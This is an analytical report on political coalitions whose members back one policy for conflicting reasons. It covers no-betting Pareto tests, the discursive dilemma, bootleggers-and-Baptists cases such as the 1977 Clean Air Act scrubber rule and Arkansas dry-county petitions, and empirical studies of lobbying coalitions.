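Suppose a partner gains g if a policy turns out her way and loses l if it turns out the other way, both compared with having no policy. If p is the chance that it turns out her way, her expected gain is pg − (1 − p)l, and she supports the policy when p is greater than l/(g + l).

Now suppose a second partner has the same stakes but needs the opposite outcome, and both partners accept the same p. The second partner's chance of success is 1 − p, so he supports the policy when 1 − p is greater than l/(g + l), that is, when p is less than g/(g + l). Some value of p can satisfy both partners only if l/(g + l) is less than g/(g + l), which requires g to be greater than l.

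| Gain g | Loss l | Chance of success each partner needs | Shared beliefs at which both support the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | above 1/3 | between 1/3 and 2/3 |
| 1 | 1 | above 1/2 | none |
| 1 | 5 | above 5/6 | none |

When the stakes are equal, each partner needs a better than even chance of gaining to support the policy, and they can't both have one. If evidence brings them to a shared probability other than 50 per cent, exactly one of them withdraws support. At exactly 50 per cent, neither cares whether the policy passes. When the loss is larger than the gain, evidence can make both withdraw, as the duellists do at any shared probability between 1/6 and 5/6.

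Partners rarely have the same stakes. If their gains are g₁ and g₂ and their losses l₁ and l₂, the same algebra shows that they can both support the policy under one shared belief only if g₁ × g₂ is greater than l₁ × l₂. So a shared belief can be possible even when one partner has a lot to lose, if the other has little to lose. If the first stands to gain 6 or lose 1, and the second to gain 1 or lose 3, both will support the policy as long as they agree that the outcome that benefits the first has a probability between 1/7 and 1/4.

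Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a test of this kind for financial trades. A trade passes if everyone involved wants it and would still want it under some shared belief, even if none of them holds that belief. In their example of a trade that fails, Ann and Bill each bet a dollar on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year's time. Ann thinks the chance is two thirds and Bill thinks it is one third, so each expects to turn a dollar into $1.33. But one's gain is the other's loss, so no shared belief would make both want the bet.

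Agnes and Barry disagree more than Ann and Bill do, yet their deal passes because it doesn't depend on their disagreement. Agnes has an idea for a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose $1 million if it fails. She puts the chance of success at 90 per cent but won't risk her own money. Barry puts it at 30 per cent and offers to put up the $1 million in return for half the profit. Since he stands to gain $5 million or lose $1 million, he would invest at any chance above 1/6, and Agnes no longer risks anything.

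Gilboa and colleagues also prove that a trade has such a shared belief exactly when, for every weighting of the parties' interests, the weighted total rises in at least one possible outcome. The duel has none, because if the two duellists' interests count equally, the total falls by 4 whoever wins. An observer needs to know only the stakes to check this, not anybody's beliefs. That should help in politics, where partners usually announce what they want from a law but seldom say how likely they think the law is to achieve it.

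### What the test assumes

The g and l test assumes that partners weigh probabilities against stakes, that the policy turns out either one way or the other, and that g and l measure everything the partners care about. The duel shows how much depends on the stakes. Suppose that backing down now means disgrace, which each man values at −3 instead of the original 0. Compared with backing down, he gains 4 by winning and loses only 2 by dying. He will fight at any chance of winning above 1/3, so two men who agree that the odds are even will both turn up. The duel would look the same from outside, but the men no longer need contradictory beliefs to agree to it. Likewise, partners who dread having no policy at all can agree on one without contradictory beliefs.

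The test also applies to partners who want opposed next steps, if each partner's support depends on who wins the later quarrel. Suppose each values the policy's immediate effect at b, and then gains or loses w depending on whose next step follows. The gain from winning, g, is then w + b, and the loss from losing, l, is w − b. Because b is positive, g is greater than l, and both partners can support the policy while sharing one forecast. If w is 3 and b is 1, that forecast can put either partner's chance of winning anywhere between 1/3 and 2/3. If b is larger than w, they will support the policy even when they are sure to lose the quarrel. Partners with opposed predictions have no shared benefit of this kind unless the policy also does something both want.

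The test detects only agreements that depend on somebody being mistaken, so passing it doesn't make an agreement genuine by Mongin's standard. The cynics and the sentimentalists in his second bridge story share all their beliefs, so they pass, but he still gives their unanimity no weight.

It also treats beliefs differently from values. When Alice, who likes apples, swaps fruit with Bob, who likes bananas, the same equations describe their trade and Ann and Bill's bet. But nobody would try to talk Alice out of liking apples, whereas the price of oil will prove either Ann or Bill wrong. The economist Darrell Duffie objects that beliefs and tastes are both part of a person's preferences, and that behaviour alone can't separate them. A person who bets on expensive oil may think it likely, or may need the money more if it happens. Gilboa and colleagues reply in their 2014 paper that people do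 treat the two differently, since they ask experts for probabilities and accuse one another of wishful thinking, but rarely call a taste mistaken. Beliefs and tastes are probably easier to separate in politics than in a market, because partners argue in public about what a law will do, though they may exaggerate their confidence.

### Counting unanimity only where beliefs agree

In 2004, Gilboa and colleagues restricted the Pareto principle to options for which everyone agrees on the probability of each outcome. They proved that society's values must then combine the individuals' values, and that society's probabilities must combine the individuals' probabilities, as in a weighted average. If each duellist gives himself a 90 per cent chance of winning and society takes simple averages, each man's chance becomes 50 per cent, and the average value of either result is (1 − 5)/2 = −2. Society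 therefore ranks the duel below no duel, although both men prefer to fight.

But people can agree on a probability and still all be wrong. Mongin had considered his own repair, which would count unanimity only if people agree on both the probabilities and the values behind it. He gave it up because of an example with an urn that holds nine black balls and one white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer then asks each of them whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Anyone who drew a black ball thinks the other person probably did too, so the number is probably zero, which is even. Anyone who drew the white ball thinks the other person probably drew a black one, so the number is probably one, which is odd. If both people answer "odd", the observer can work out that both drew the white ball, so the number is two and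 their shared answer is wrong.

Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, point out that the 2004 repair also suffers from complementary ignorance, and that averaging people's beliefs hides the private information that would correct those beliefs. They further object that one theorem shouldn't settle both what society ought to believe, a question of evidence, and how it ought to weigh people's interests, a question of ethics. Their own results use separate conditions for each.

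In the urn example, the problem disappears once the two people hear each other's answers, because each can then infer what the other drew. Partners who never discuss their reasons may likewise each hold part of the evidence that would change both their minds.

*Pareto efficiency with different beliefs*, by Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, proposes a stricter test than the no-betting one, under which each person's actual beliefs must imply that everyone is better off with the option. Suppose two partners need opposite outcomes, each stands to gain 2 or lose 1, and each is 90 per cent sure of winning. They pass the no-betting test because both would support the policy if they thought the two outcomes equally likely. They fail the stricter test because each believes the other has only a 10 per cent chance of winning, and the other would need more than 33 per cent to benefit on average. The no-betting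 test can therefore approve a policy whose supporters rely on contradictory beliefs, provided that some shared belief would also have led them all to support it.

Crès and Tvede (2018), in *Regulation of trades based on differences in beliefs*, argue that no regulator can apply tests like these consistently. Their argument starts by adding two people to Ann and Bill's bet. Cai shares Ann's beliefs and will have plenty of money if oil is expensive but hardly any if it is cheap. Djal shares Bill's beliefs and has the opposite problem.

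1. A regulator should allow Cai to insure himself with Ann, and Djal with Bill, because within each pair the beliefs are the same.
2. If it allows each of these deals, it should allow both side by side.
3. Everyone's payments would then be exactly the same as if Ann had bet against Bill while Cai and Djal had insured each other.
4. A regulator that allows two unrelated trades should still allow one of them when the other drops out, so it must allow Ann's bet against Bill.

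Crès and Tvede prove that only a regulator who permits every voluntary trade can meet all these conditions. Their proof seems to be a weaker objection to a test for laws than to a test for trades, because it works by regrouping the traders, and a coalition can't enact a law for some of its partners and not for others. Another of Duffie's objections is that nobody has a compelling reason to stop consenting adults from speculating. This is also weaker against a test for laws, because a law binds people who never consented to the gamble.

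### When people hold ranges of probabilities

The results so far assume that each person has an exact probability, which is a strong assumption for a war or a new technology. In *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, Gilboa and Samuelson accept that the no-betting test may be too narrow for people who don't have one. "Multiple priors" models instead give each person a range of probabilities. In one common version, a person clearly prefers a policy only if it does better at every probability in the range.

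*Robust Social Decisions* (Danan, Gajdos and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which the French government thinks the chance of 4°C of warming under some European climate policy is between 10 and 50 per cent, while the British government thinks it is between 40 and 60. To honour every preference that both governments clearly hold, as the Pareto principle requires, the European Commission must use probabilities that both find plausible, between 40 and 50 per cent. The principle can therefore work despite some disagreement about probabilities. But if the French range were 10 to 30 per cent, the ranges wouldn't overlap, and the Commission could follow the principle only by giving one government's interests no weight. For such cases, the paper proposes a weaker principle that counts unanimity only when everyone values the possible outcomes in the same way. It lets the Commission use any probability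 from 10 to 60 per cent.

Even people who share the same range of probabilities can agree spuriously. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, imagine two politicians with opposed ideologies comparing a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to each. In one outcome the reform gives the first politician 30 and the second −70, and in the other these payoffs are reversed. Both put the chance of the first outcome between 20 and 80 per cent. Neither can say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, because the first expects to gain 10 if the chance is 80 per cent, and the second expects to gain 10 if it is 20 per cent. They agree only by relying on opposite ends of the range, and their payoffs add up to −40 in either outcome.

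Kurata and Nakamura prove that a society which honours agreements of this kind must, in most cases, take its values from a single person. Under the g and l test, each politician needs a chance above 70 per cent, so evidence that narrows their shared range to between 30 and 70 per cent will end the agreement. Research that both camps accept may leave an alliance intact if it doesn't narrow the range that far.

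### A verdict without a majority for any of its grounds

Reasons can conflict even when they don't concern gains and losses. In 1986 the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described a problem that later writers call the discursive dilemma. Suppose that the law awards damages only if the defendant had a duty of care and was negligent. One judge accepts both conditions, another accepts only the duty, and the third accepts only the negligence. Two of the three judges refuse damages, but each does so for a reason that the other two judges reject.

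In *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, Nehring (2005) gives a version with a unanimous verdict. Here the law awards damages only if the defendant had a duty of care, was negligent, and caused damage by his negligence.

| | Duty of care | Negligence | Caused the damage | Award damages? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
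| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge refuses damages on a ground that the other two reject. If the panel voted on each condition separately, it would have to award damages that every member thinks the defendant doesn't owe. At most one judge can be right about the whole case, but all three may be right about the verdict, because one missing condition is enough to defeat the claim. The duellists cannot both be right in this way. The judges can announce the result without a theory, as Sunstein would allow, but no ground they gave would have majority support, and a later court would have little guidance.

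In this example the panel can avoid the conflict by accepting a condition only when more than two thirds of its members do. Fewer than a third then reject any one of the three conditions, so at least one member must accept them all and favour damages. Nehring proves that some other decisions have no such remedy. If a decision requires, say, two out of four criteria, any method of voting on the criteria separately can overturn a unanimous verdict, unless one voter decides everything.

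Nehring argues that whether a group should follow its unanimous verdict or its votes on the reasons depends on why its members have a say. When they share an interest in the result, the group should normally follow the verdict. If three friends reject a restaurant because one dislikes the price, another the noise and the third the menu, they shouldn't have to eat there. When members share responsibility for a decision, as judges do, their reasons matter more and their unanimity less. Partners in a political campaign are in both positions, since they pursue their own interests through a law that other people must obey. Their agreement is a good reason for them to campaign together but, by Nehring's standard, a much weaker reason for a legislature to do what they ask.

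## Why do moral campaigners and profiteers back the same rule?

People who expect to make money from a law often campaign for it alongside people who want it on moral grounds. The American economist Bruce Yandle came across this in 1976, when he joined a presidential council that reviewed proposed regulations. He was surprised that industries did not always oppose costly rules, and that some feared he would get rid of them. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) explains this using laws that close bars and liquor shops on Sundays.

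### Sunday closing laws

Baptists campaign openly for Sunday closing laws because they think it wrong to sell alcohol on the Sabbath. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, like the laws because their legal competitors have to shut for the day. They keep quiet about this and give money to politicians. A politician needs both a respectable reason for his vote and funds for the next election, so he can praise the Baptists' cause while accepting the bootleggers' contributions. Yandle thought officials liked the laws too, because a rule that shuts every bar on the same day is easy to administer.

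The Baptists hope people will stay sober on Sunday, and the bootleggers hope they will drink moonshine. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle (1999) pointed out that bootleggers would support a Sunday ban on selling alcohol but never a ban on drinking it, because they want to limit competition, not consumption.

Baptists and bootleggers can both support a law closing bars on Sundays without either group being wrong about its effects. Suppose a hundred people in a town would drink in its bars on a Sunday, and that when the bars close, seventy stay sober and thirty go to the bootlegger. Both groups could expect this result and support the law, the Baptists because seventy people stay sober and the bootlegger because he has thirty customers. They would still disagree about the next step, since the Baptists would want the sheriff to find the still. Their alliance would rest on opposed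 predictions only if the Baptists' support depended on hardly anyone switching to moonshine and the bootleggers' support depended on nearly everyone switching.

The Center for Growth and Opportunity, a research centre, cites a 2011 study by Michael Lovenheim and Daniel Steefel that found little change in the rate of fatal crashes in states that repealed their bans on Sunday alcohol sales. That suggests the bans had not kept many dangerous drinkers sober, though some of those drinkers may have bought their beer on Saturday.

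Yandle's 1999 article also makes his strongest claim, that durable social regulation develops when both kinds of group demand it. He argued that neither moral appeals nor campaign contributions are enough alone. Once the law passes, the bootleggers can rely on the Baptists to make sure officials enforce it. In 1983 he had added that a rule won through a hard political struggle is difficult to reform unless new technology, population shifts, changes in costs or new information alter what its backers get from it. His own example fits the claim awkwardly, since the 1983 article ends by remarking that bootleggers and Baptists may have agitated for a century, but the saloon is still there and usually opens on Sundays.

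### Do the partners have to meet?

Yandle and his grandson, the economist Adam Smith, expanded the idea into a book in 2014. They do not claim that preachers and moonshiners conspire. Reviewing the book for the Independent Institute, Art Carden describes three ways a moral campaign can arise. Sometimes the Baptists organise by themselves, as actual Baptists did for Sunday closing, and need no contact with the bootleggers. Sometimes the bootleggers donate to sincere campaigners. In the debate over Barack Obama's health reform, for instance, Walmart gave a large sum to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, and signed a letter with it and a trade union. Sometimes a business sets up its own campaign group, a practice Americans call "astroturf" after the artificial grass.

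In the astroturf case there is only one partner, so a legislature can learn from the apparent agreement only that the business wants the law. Donations are harder to judge because the campaigners believe what they say, but might not have said it as loudly, or about that bill, without the money.

Even when both partners are genuine, they may need a go-between. Simmons, in *Bootleggers, Baptists, and political entrepreneurs*, thinks the preacher and the moonshiner are unlikely ever to meet. More probably, each deals separately with a politician, official or lobbyist who has noticed that one law would please both. Simmons calls such people political entrepreneurs.

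### The rule that every new power station must scrub

Yandle's favourite example from the 1970s concerns coal. Burning coal releases sulphur dioxide, and the amount depends on where the coal comes from. In *The Clean Air Act, the Electric Utilities, and the Coal Market*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, Thomasian (1982) calculated that a 500-megawatt power station without controls could emit about 92,000 tons a year with high-sulphur coal and about 7,700 with low-sulphur coal. Much of the high-sulphur coal lay in the Midwest and the East, and western coal was generally low in sulphur.

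In 1971 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited new coal plants to 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units of heat. Utilities could choose how to comply, and most burned low-sulphur coal rather than install scrubbers, expensive equipment that removes sulphur from flue gas. Producers of high-sulphur coal could see that they were losing customers to western mines.

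When Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1976 and 1977, it had to decide whether to lower the 1.2-pound ceiling and whether to require scrubbers, which made four laws possible. The legal scholars Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler traced the bargaining in a 1980 article, which the Cato Institute's *The Clean Air Act* summarises.

| | Scrubbers optional | Scrubbers compulsory |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling stays at 1.2 | Environmentalists and eastern coal opposed it | Environmentalists and eastern coal backed it |
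| Ceiling lowered | Eastern coal opposed it, and environmentalists did not press for it | The environmentalists' favourite, but utilities and eastern coal opposed it |

Eastern coal producers liked the rule requiring scrubbers because a utility that must install one whatever coal it burns has little reason to pay for low-sulfur coal from Wyoming. They also needed the emissions ceiling to stay the same, since utilities burning their coal would have had trouble meeting a lower one even with scrubbers.

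Environmentalists had less obvious reasons for supporting scrubbers. Utilities had been trying to meet air quality standards at their existing plants with "intermittent" controls, which applied only when pollution peaked and were hard for outsiders to verify. Scrubbers were a known technology that regulators could require everywhere. Campaigners also wanted to protect the clean air of the West, where utilities already burned local low-sulphur coal and only scrubbers would reduce emissions further. There was also a public health argument, because President Carter planned to convert power stations from oil to coal and the EPA (1977) announced that scrubbers were the best protection against the extra pollution.

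The United Mine Workers lobbied alongside the National Clean Air Coalition. Surprisingly for an environmentalist, a Sierra Club spokesman complained that cheap western coal was making it hard for eastern high-sulphur coal to find buyers. Congress added wording that favoured "locally available coal" and required new plants to cut their emissions by a percentage, whatever fuel they used. The EPA's final rule, in 1979, kept the ceiling on emissions and required plants to remove 90 per cent of the sulphur dioxide, or 70 per cent if their emissions ended up below 0.6 pounds.

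Under a percentage rule, the station burning high-sulphur coal could remove 90 per cent of its 92,000 tons and still emit about 9,200, more than the other station emits without a scrubber.

### Who gained, and what it cost

Thomasian's study compared the new rule with the old one and with a scheme that would let a new plant avoid some of the cost by paying for cuts at an older plant nearby. These are its projections for 2000, in 1980 dollars.

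| | Sulphur dioxide (million tons) | Annual cost of control ($ billion) | Western coal shipped east (million tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 rule | 22.8 | 9.8 | 151 |
| Scrubber rule | 21.0 | 14.1 | 127 |
| Trading between old and new plants | 21.0 | 10.8 | 149 |

The scrubber rule would cut emissions by 1.8 million tons for an extra $4.3 billion a year, or about $2,400 a ton. Trading would achieve the same cut for about $550 a ton. Electricity customers would pay most of the difference, and eastern coal producers would gain less from the rule than they had hoped. It would keep 24 million tons of western coal out of their markets, but western shipments there would still rise to nearly six times the 1979 level because western coal was cheaper to mine.

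Environmentalists got cleaner air than the 1971 rule would have given them, though Ackerman and Hassler argued that compulsory scrubbing would cost tens of billions of dollars and leave the air in some populous areas worse. Lowell Smith, an EPA official, and his former colleague Russell Randle, writing in a private capacity, replied in *Comment on Beyond the New Deal* (1981) that the critics had mostly attacked a 1978 draft. By their figures, the final rule would cut emissions in 1995 by 14 per cent nationally compared with the 1971 rule, and by 3 per cent in the Midwest, for $48 billion of capital spending instead of $40 billion. Those figures assume a cheap new "dry" scrubber, and utilities had begun to build only three full-scale plants with one. The Budget Office expected capital spending to more than double, from $14 billion to $33.4 billion. On either estimate the rule reduced pollution,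 and the serious complaint is that Congress could have achieved the same reduction for much less money.

The owners of old power stations may have gained most, since the rule did not apply to their plants. The rule made new plants more expensive, which made it more attractive to keep old ones running. According to NYU Law's description of their book, the legal scholars Richard Revesz and Jack Lienke blame the exemption for keeping some old plants open decades longer than legislators expected, and they put the resulting deaths in the hundreds of thousands. Congress created the exemption in 1970, before the alliance existed, so the alliance is responsible only for making it more valuable.

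### Emissions trading and the end of the alliance

The partners fell out almost as soon as they had won the 1977 amendments, which left the EPA to decide how strict the new standard should be. *EPA bends to industry pressure on coal NSPS*, in *Ecology Law Quarterly*, describes the fight that followed between environmentalists and the coal industry and utilities. After the EPA published its final rule, environmentalists challenged it in court as too lax, while utilities challenged it as too strict. The court upheld the rule in 1981.

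Acid rain then gave the environmentalists a new aim. The sulphur dioxide that caused it came largely from existing coal plants, and one of the cheapest remedies was to switch those plants to low-sulphur coal, a switch the eastern producers had joined the alliance to prevent. Legislators who wanted a law on acid rain at first tried to satisfy the eastern producers. Meyer and Yandle (1987), in *The Political Economy of Acid Rain*, examined the only two bills that reached a committee vote in the early 1980s, neither of which allowed utilities to comply by switching fuel. A Senate committee approved one by 16 votes to 2, a House committee rejected the other by 10 to 9, and neither went any further.

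Congress ended this protection in 1990. The new law capped sulphur dioxide from power stations at roughly nine million tons a year from 2000 and gave utilities a fixed number of allowances, each permitting one ton of emissions. Each year a utility had to hand in enough allowances to cover its emissions. It could sell or save any left over, and it could cut emissions however it liked, including by buying western coal.

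*The Political Economy of Market-Based Environmental Policy* (Joskow and Schmalensee, 1998) examines how Congress divided these allowances, which people expected to be worth about $5 billion a year. (Schmalensee had helped prepare the administration's proposals.) The states that mined and burned high-sulphur coal failed to block the law and received fewer allowances than several plausible formulas would have given them. They did win some extra allowances for 1995 to 1999 under a provision that favoured the use of eastern coal. By 1995, according to Swift (1996), railways had invested in new capacity, the price of low-sulphur coal was falling, and compliance costs were remarkably low.

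Emissions trading was probably only part of why the alliance broke. It removed the mandate that the eastern producers depended on, when the environmentalists no longer needed their help. The case fits Yandle's claim in that the policy held while both partners wanted it. But thirteen years passed between the amendments and the change of policy, and the partners had been suing or opposing each other for most of that time.

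### Petitions in dry counties

Economists have seldom tested the bootleggers-and-Baptists model on a set of similar cases, but one test involves actual churches and liquor sellers. Many counties in Arkansas banned alcohol sales in the decades after national Prohibition ended. Since 1993, anyone who wants a vote on lifting such a ban must collect signatures from 38 per cent of the county's registered voters. Churches want the county to stay dry, and so do the liquor stores just across the county line, because residents of the dry county drive over to buy from them.

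Horpedahl (2020), in *Arkansas' Alcohol Fight*, used campaign committees' mandatory financial reports, newspapers and church newsletters to identify at least 21 attempts to legalise alcohol sales since 1993. Ten collected enough signatures to reach the ballot, and voters approved all ten. Turnout rarely exceeds half of registered voters, so a successful petition already has more signatures than the measure needs votes. Opponents therefore have to stop the petition, usually by having lawyers persuade a court to strike out signatures.

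The clearest comparison is between two campaigns in Sharp County, Arkansas, which Horpedahl describes in an article for the Cato Institute. In 2008 a church committee raised about $18,000 to oppose a petition to legalise alcohol sales, and a second committee raised about $56,000 from liquor stores and distributors. Together they spent 94.5 per cent of their money on legal fees, and the Arkansas Supreme Court threw out enough signatures to stop the vote. The churches were unhappy when the courts merged the two lawsuits, and one of their members denied taking alcohol money. In 2012 the liquor stores stayed out of the campaign. The churches raised about $11,000 and spent most of it on advertising, and the county legalised sales.

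The pattern holds more widely. Eleven counties legalised sales between 2006 and 2020, and in ten of them the liquor stores had formed no committee or had raised very little. In the other, Saline County, the stores raised $157,500, but the other side raised more than $700,000, mostly from Walmart. Where petitions failed, liquor stores had nearly always funded the opposition, including with more than $300,000 in Johnson County in 2016.

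This is good evidence that the churches needed the money, but much weaker evidence that the liquor stores needed the churches. A judge who counts signatures doesn't care whether the challenger has a moral case, and nearly every county with liquor store money also had some church opposition, so Horpedahl had hardly any campaigns by stores alone to compare. The churches may well have helped. Local reporters usually interviewed a pastor and left out the liquor stores, and one pastor announced that his church would publicly post the names of everyone who signed, though the petition had succeeded in a neighbouring county where he did the same. The stores also chose where to spend and may have avoided counties where they expected to lose.

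Moral campaigners and profiteers rarely joined forces openly, but some were willing to. A Baptist pastor who opposed a statewide measure in 2014 said he had already worked with feminists against pornography and with Mississippi casinos against gambling in Arkansas.

### A theory or a label?

Yandle wrote in 1999 that once someone explains the theory, bootleggers and Baptists seem to be everywhere. Other writers have found them behind tobacco regulation, the North American Free Trade Agreement, the Kyoto climate treaty and rules on shipping wine across state lines. A critic may reasonably ask what would not count, since almost any law has supporters who call it right and others who profit from it, and the roles are easy to reassign. Yandle's 1983 article presents the American Medical Association as a trade body that resents regulation, while Lee's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters*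 lists it among the Baptists for Obama's health reform, though doctors had plenty of money at stake. Smith and Yandle describe the 2008 bank bailout as having a bootlegger but no Baptist, but Carden, who likes their book, suggests that the pensioners who defended the bailout at one of his talks were probably the Baptists.

Some of Yandle's friends had the same worry early on. In Boudreaux and Meiners's *The Legacy of Bruce Yandle* (2020), his former colleague Richard McKenzie recalls that people at the department's coffee table asked what was wrong with an argument so "neat and settled". Yandle's answer in 1999 was that nobody should expect anything else, since every political act serves some interest. This defends the theory's truth but gives up much of its content.

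His better defence is that the theory predicts the details of a law. Profiteers should care much more about a law's wording than its principle, so we should expect laws to require particular technologies and impose lighter duties on existing firms, even where a simple limit or a tax would be enough. The scrubber rule fits this prediction very well, but Yandle used it to illustrate the theory, so it is a weak test.

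Lee makes a different objection, that some laws seem to pass without the hidden financial backers Smith and Yandle think a moral appeal needs, as a sailing boat needs wind. When shops raise their prices after a hurricane, voters are furious, and politicians ban "price gouging" to avoid losing the next election. Local shopkeepers have little reason to want such a law, and it doesn't need an organised moral campaign either. Lee still thinks the model is useful, but argues that it leaves out voters, whose anger alone can sometimes get a law passed.

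The model also has trouble explaining why one alliance forms and another does not. In 1977, producers of western low-sulphur coal would have profited from a lower ceiling with optional scrubbers, and environmentalists had good reasons to want clean coal to replace dirty coal. The theory would have explained a victory by this pair of bootleggers and Baptists just as easily. The actual outcome resulted from the history of the quarrel over existing plants, the political strength of eastern coal in Congress, and the order in which the four options were rejected. Horpedahl similarly admits that he cannot say why the liquor stores in Sharp County gave up after 2008.

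Defenders reply that the theory was never meant to predict every coalition. Susan Dudley, who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, argues in *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018) that the pattern is universal, but that institutions can strengthen or weaken it and different moral arguments succeed under different administrations. Smith and Yandle also describe an alliance that lost. In late nineteenth-century London, publicans and Methodists both tried to suppress the Salvation Army, which was drawing away the publicans' drinkers and the Methodists' congregations. The campaign failed after *The Times* defended the Army's right to speak.

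A rule isn't necessarily flawed because someone profits from it, although the word "bootlegger" suggests that it is, and people make the same inference when they accuse AI companies of seeking regulation for profit. When courts and officials restricted logging on public land to protect the northern spotted owl in the early 1990s, the price of timber rose, and the timber company Weyerhaeuser, which had its own forests, reported an 81 per cent rise in quarterly earnings. That gave the company a reason to welcome the restrictions, but we can't tell from its profit whether the owl needed them.

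Defenders can accept this and say that motives don't matter in either direction. Carden's example is occupational licensing in Alabama, which keeps out competitors even if the people who ask for it care only about safety. That is fair, but then the argument against the rule has to rest on its effects, and a legislator can use the bootleggers only as a clue to where those effects might be. In the same volume as McKenzie's recollections, the economist Sean Mulholland describes how safety campaigners and equipment makers both stood to gain when the United States required tyre-pressure sensors in new cars. He objects that the requirement costs billions of dollars a year and may even make driving less safe. If he is right about that, it would be a bad rule even if nobody had profited from the sensors.

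## Do mixed coalitions win, and do their laws last?

In Arkansas, churches rarely stopped a petition to legalise alcohol sales unless the liquor stores paid for the lawyers. Political scientists' larger studies of coalitions have produced conflicting results. *Power to the Partners* (Dwidar, 2025) lists five studies that found a positive link between coalition building and policy outcomes, and four that found no link or a negative one. Dwidar followed more than 1,700 coalitions that lobbied for social and economic justice in American national politics, and concluded that only some kinds win consistently, above all those whose members have different backgrounds and specialties.

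### What the lobbying studies counted

In *Strange Bedfellows* (2017), Phinney studied the lobbying that preceded the American welfare reform of 1996. Groups that speak for poor people have little money, and Phinney argues that they compensate by lobbying with partners unlike themselves. The partners pool different resources, and together they can show legislators that a proposal appeals to people who usually disagree. Phinney's evidence is a qualitative study of one reform, so it helps explain how a mixed coalition might gain influence but doesn't show how often one wins.

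One of the proposals in that debate was the "family cap", which denied extra benefit to a mother who had another child while on welfare. Capital News Service's *Family Cap Unifies Abortion Debates Two Sides* (1995) reported that anti-abortion campaigners in Maryland opposed the cap because they thought it would push poor women into abortions, while abortion-rights groups thought government should stay out of decisions about having children. Nationally, according to The Nation's *For Her Own Good*, the opponents ranged from the Catholic bishops to the National Organization for Women. Their reasons were compatible because having no cap would satisfy all of them, though they still disagreed about whether public health insurance should pay for abortions. In September 1995 the Senate took the cap out of its welfare bill. The final law left the choice to the states, and about twenty adopted a cap.

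*When Diversity Works* (Junk, 2019) examined 122 coalitions on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. A coalition was diverse if it united different social and economic interests, such as business associations and campaigning charities, and successful if it got the policy it wanted. Diverse coalitions did significantly better than uniform ones on issues that attracted many lobbyists, but worse on issues that attracted few.

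Junk's explanation is that policymakers who face a crowd of lobbyists fear the consequences of a decision without broad support, and that the same pressure makes coalition partners cooperate. On a quiet issue, a coalition's breadth doesn't reassure policymakers, but its partners still have to coordinate and risk their reputations by appearing together. The explanation is plausible, but 122 coalitions over 50 issues average only two or three per issue, so there can't be many close comparisons behind the contrast between crowded and quiet issues.

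The largest study, *Prioritized Interests* (Lorenz 2017), covers 4,757 bills that members of the US Congress introduced between 2005 and 2014. Most bills die in committee, usually because the chair never takes them up. Lorenz tested whether a chair was more likely to take up a bill with diverse backers. He counted the distinct industries and causes among the organisations that supported each bill, and subtracted the number among its opponents. Twenty organisations from one industry count as one, while a bank, a trade union and an animal charity count as three. The analysis controlled for the sponsor's party and committee seat, the number of cosponsors, and the campaign contributions on each side.

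Lorenz found that a committee was more likely to amend a bill or send it on when its supporters represented more diverse interests. The chance was 9.3 percentage points higher for a bill one standard deviation above average diversity than for a bill one standard deviation below, a gap of about 18 distinct interests. The model's coefficients imply a rise from roughly 16 to 25 per cent for an otherwise average bill. Campaign contributions made hardly any difference, and having more supporting organisations lowered the chance.

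The coefficients also imply that when supporters already outnumber opponents, an extra supporter helps only if it represents an industry or cause that no other supporter does. The model works in log odds, so a change of 0.01 is roughly a 1 per cent change in the odds. An extra supporter changes three terms: the supporters' lead (−0.0163), the total number of groups lobbying (+0.0219) and the closeness of the contest (−0.0181). These add up to −0.0125, so the odds fall by about 1 per cent. If the newcomer also brings a new industry or cause, the model adds 0.0331, and the odds rise by about 2 per cent instead.

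These effects are small compared with the advantage of being in the majority party. Among sponsors who didn't sit on the committee, a majority member's bill had log odds 1.236 higher than a minority member's. It would take about 37 extra interests to make up the difference. Lorenz infers that lobbying mostly affects which of the majority's own bills get attention.

In LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, Lorenz illustrates the measure with two Republican bills from 2017. Organisations opposed to repealing Barack Obama's health reform represented a much wider range of interests than those in favour, and the repeal failed. Opponents of that year's tax cuts outnumbered supporters but represented fewer interests, and the cuts passed. Lorenz also found that diverse support mattered more when control of the House, the Senate and the presidency was split between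 the parties, because a committee chair then has a greater need for early signs that a bill can pass.

Dwidar (2021) studied coalitions that lobby government agencies rather than legislators. American agencies normally publish a draft rule and invite comments before they issue the final version. *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* analysed comments that groups had signed together on nearly 350 rules from 2005 to 2015. Agencies favoured the recommendations of coalitions that mixed different types of organisation, but did not favour those of bipartisan or business-dominated coalitions. Another article from the same year, *Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking*, covers groups that represent women, people of colour, Native nations and the poor. It found that working in a coalition did not by itself bring these groups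 influence on behalf of their most disadvantaged members, but the coalition's organisational diversity did matter.

None of these measures records why the partners wanted the policy. A builders' union, a mortgage lender and an estate agents' association that all want a housing subsidy form a diverse coalition by Lorenz's count, though their reasons don't conflict. Dwidar's test of bipartisan coalitions comes closest to the alliances in this report, and those coalitions gained nothing, perhaps because officials, unlike legislators, don't need votes from two parties.

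### Did the mixture cause the win?

Lobbyists choose which bills to work on, and an alliance may attract partners because it already looks likely to win. Heaney and Leifeld argue in *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions* that groups may contribute more to a coalition with members from both parties if they take bipartisanship as a sign of likely success. A study comparing winning and losing coalitions would then find more partners in the winning ones, even if those partners had done nothing to help.

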